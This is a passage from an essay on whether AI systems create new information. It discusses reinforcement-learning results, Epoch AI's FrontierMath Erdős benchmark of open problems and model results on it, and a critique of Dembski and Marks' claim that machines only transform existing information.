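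They found a similar effect in an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find compressed solutions that the starting model had rarely produced in 1,024. Because the starting model did produce them occasionally, one could argue that it already contained the solutions. On the artificial task, though, it seems fairer to say that pretraining supplied the parts and the reward selected ways of combining them.

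### Problems without a known solution

A model may answer questions on a standard maths test from memory, but it can't do that with problems nobody has solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of such problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

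Epoch AI gives a model one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models Epoch AI tried solved none. Astra disproved one statement by finding a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, it solved three more.

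Epoch AI's scorer is a test because it contains each problem's statement and a way to check any proof, but no solution. No solution was known in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), none of the models it had evaluated by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June. So Astra cannot have copied a complete solution from its training data either, unless someone had published one that everyone overlooked.

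Pretraining could still have supplied all the ingredients, such as known theorems and proofs of related results. Epoch AI also gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and the models could test their work in Lean as they went, which provides far more feedback than a single mark at the end. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. That makes it less likely that Astra's first two successes were flukes, but it doesn't show where the ability came from.

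The result also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning, because Epoch AI tested finished models. Repeating Yue and colleagues' comparison would require giving Astra's base model hundreds of attempts at the same problems. At up to $300 per attempt, 1,024 attempts at each of the 68 problems would cost up to $21 million.

### Dembski and Marks on machines and new information

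In their 2009 article, Dembski and Marks quoted the physicist Léon Brillouin, who wrote that a computing machine "does not create any new information" but usefully transforms what is already known. They applied this to search algorithms in general, including machine learning, so their claim covers these systems too. They credited the information in a successful search to the programmer, who decides how to build knowledge of the problem into the search.

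The experiments with random rewards fit this well. When a model rewarded by coin tosses gets better at mathematics, the improvement comes from what it knew beforehand, which is where Dembski and Marks would have told us to look. They could add that people wrote most of the text the model learned from, so its information does go back to intelligent sources.

The Erdős problems are harder for Dembski and Marks to account for. Nobody at OpenAI or Epoch AI knew the counterexample that Astra found, so no programmer can have put it into the search. The definitions and axioms already imply every proof, and in that sense Dembski and Marks could rightly reply that Astra only transformed them. But a human mathematician who proves a theorem also draws out what the axioms imply, and Dembski thinks that creating information is what intelligent minds do. A proof that counts as new information when a person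 finds it should also count when a machine finds it.

They could also say that the credit belongs to the people whose writing taught Astra mathematics. Those people made the result possible, as teachers and textbooks do for a human mathematician. But supplying the knowledge needed to find a solution is different from supplying the solution. Thomas, similarly, said to keep the network short but didn't say where to put the roads.

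The fact that language models learn from human writing also does little to support the argument about biology. We know that people wrote the training text because we have independent evidence of the writers. Dembski is trying to establish that the fitness landscapes on which living things evolve have an author, so he cannot assume one.
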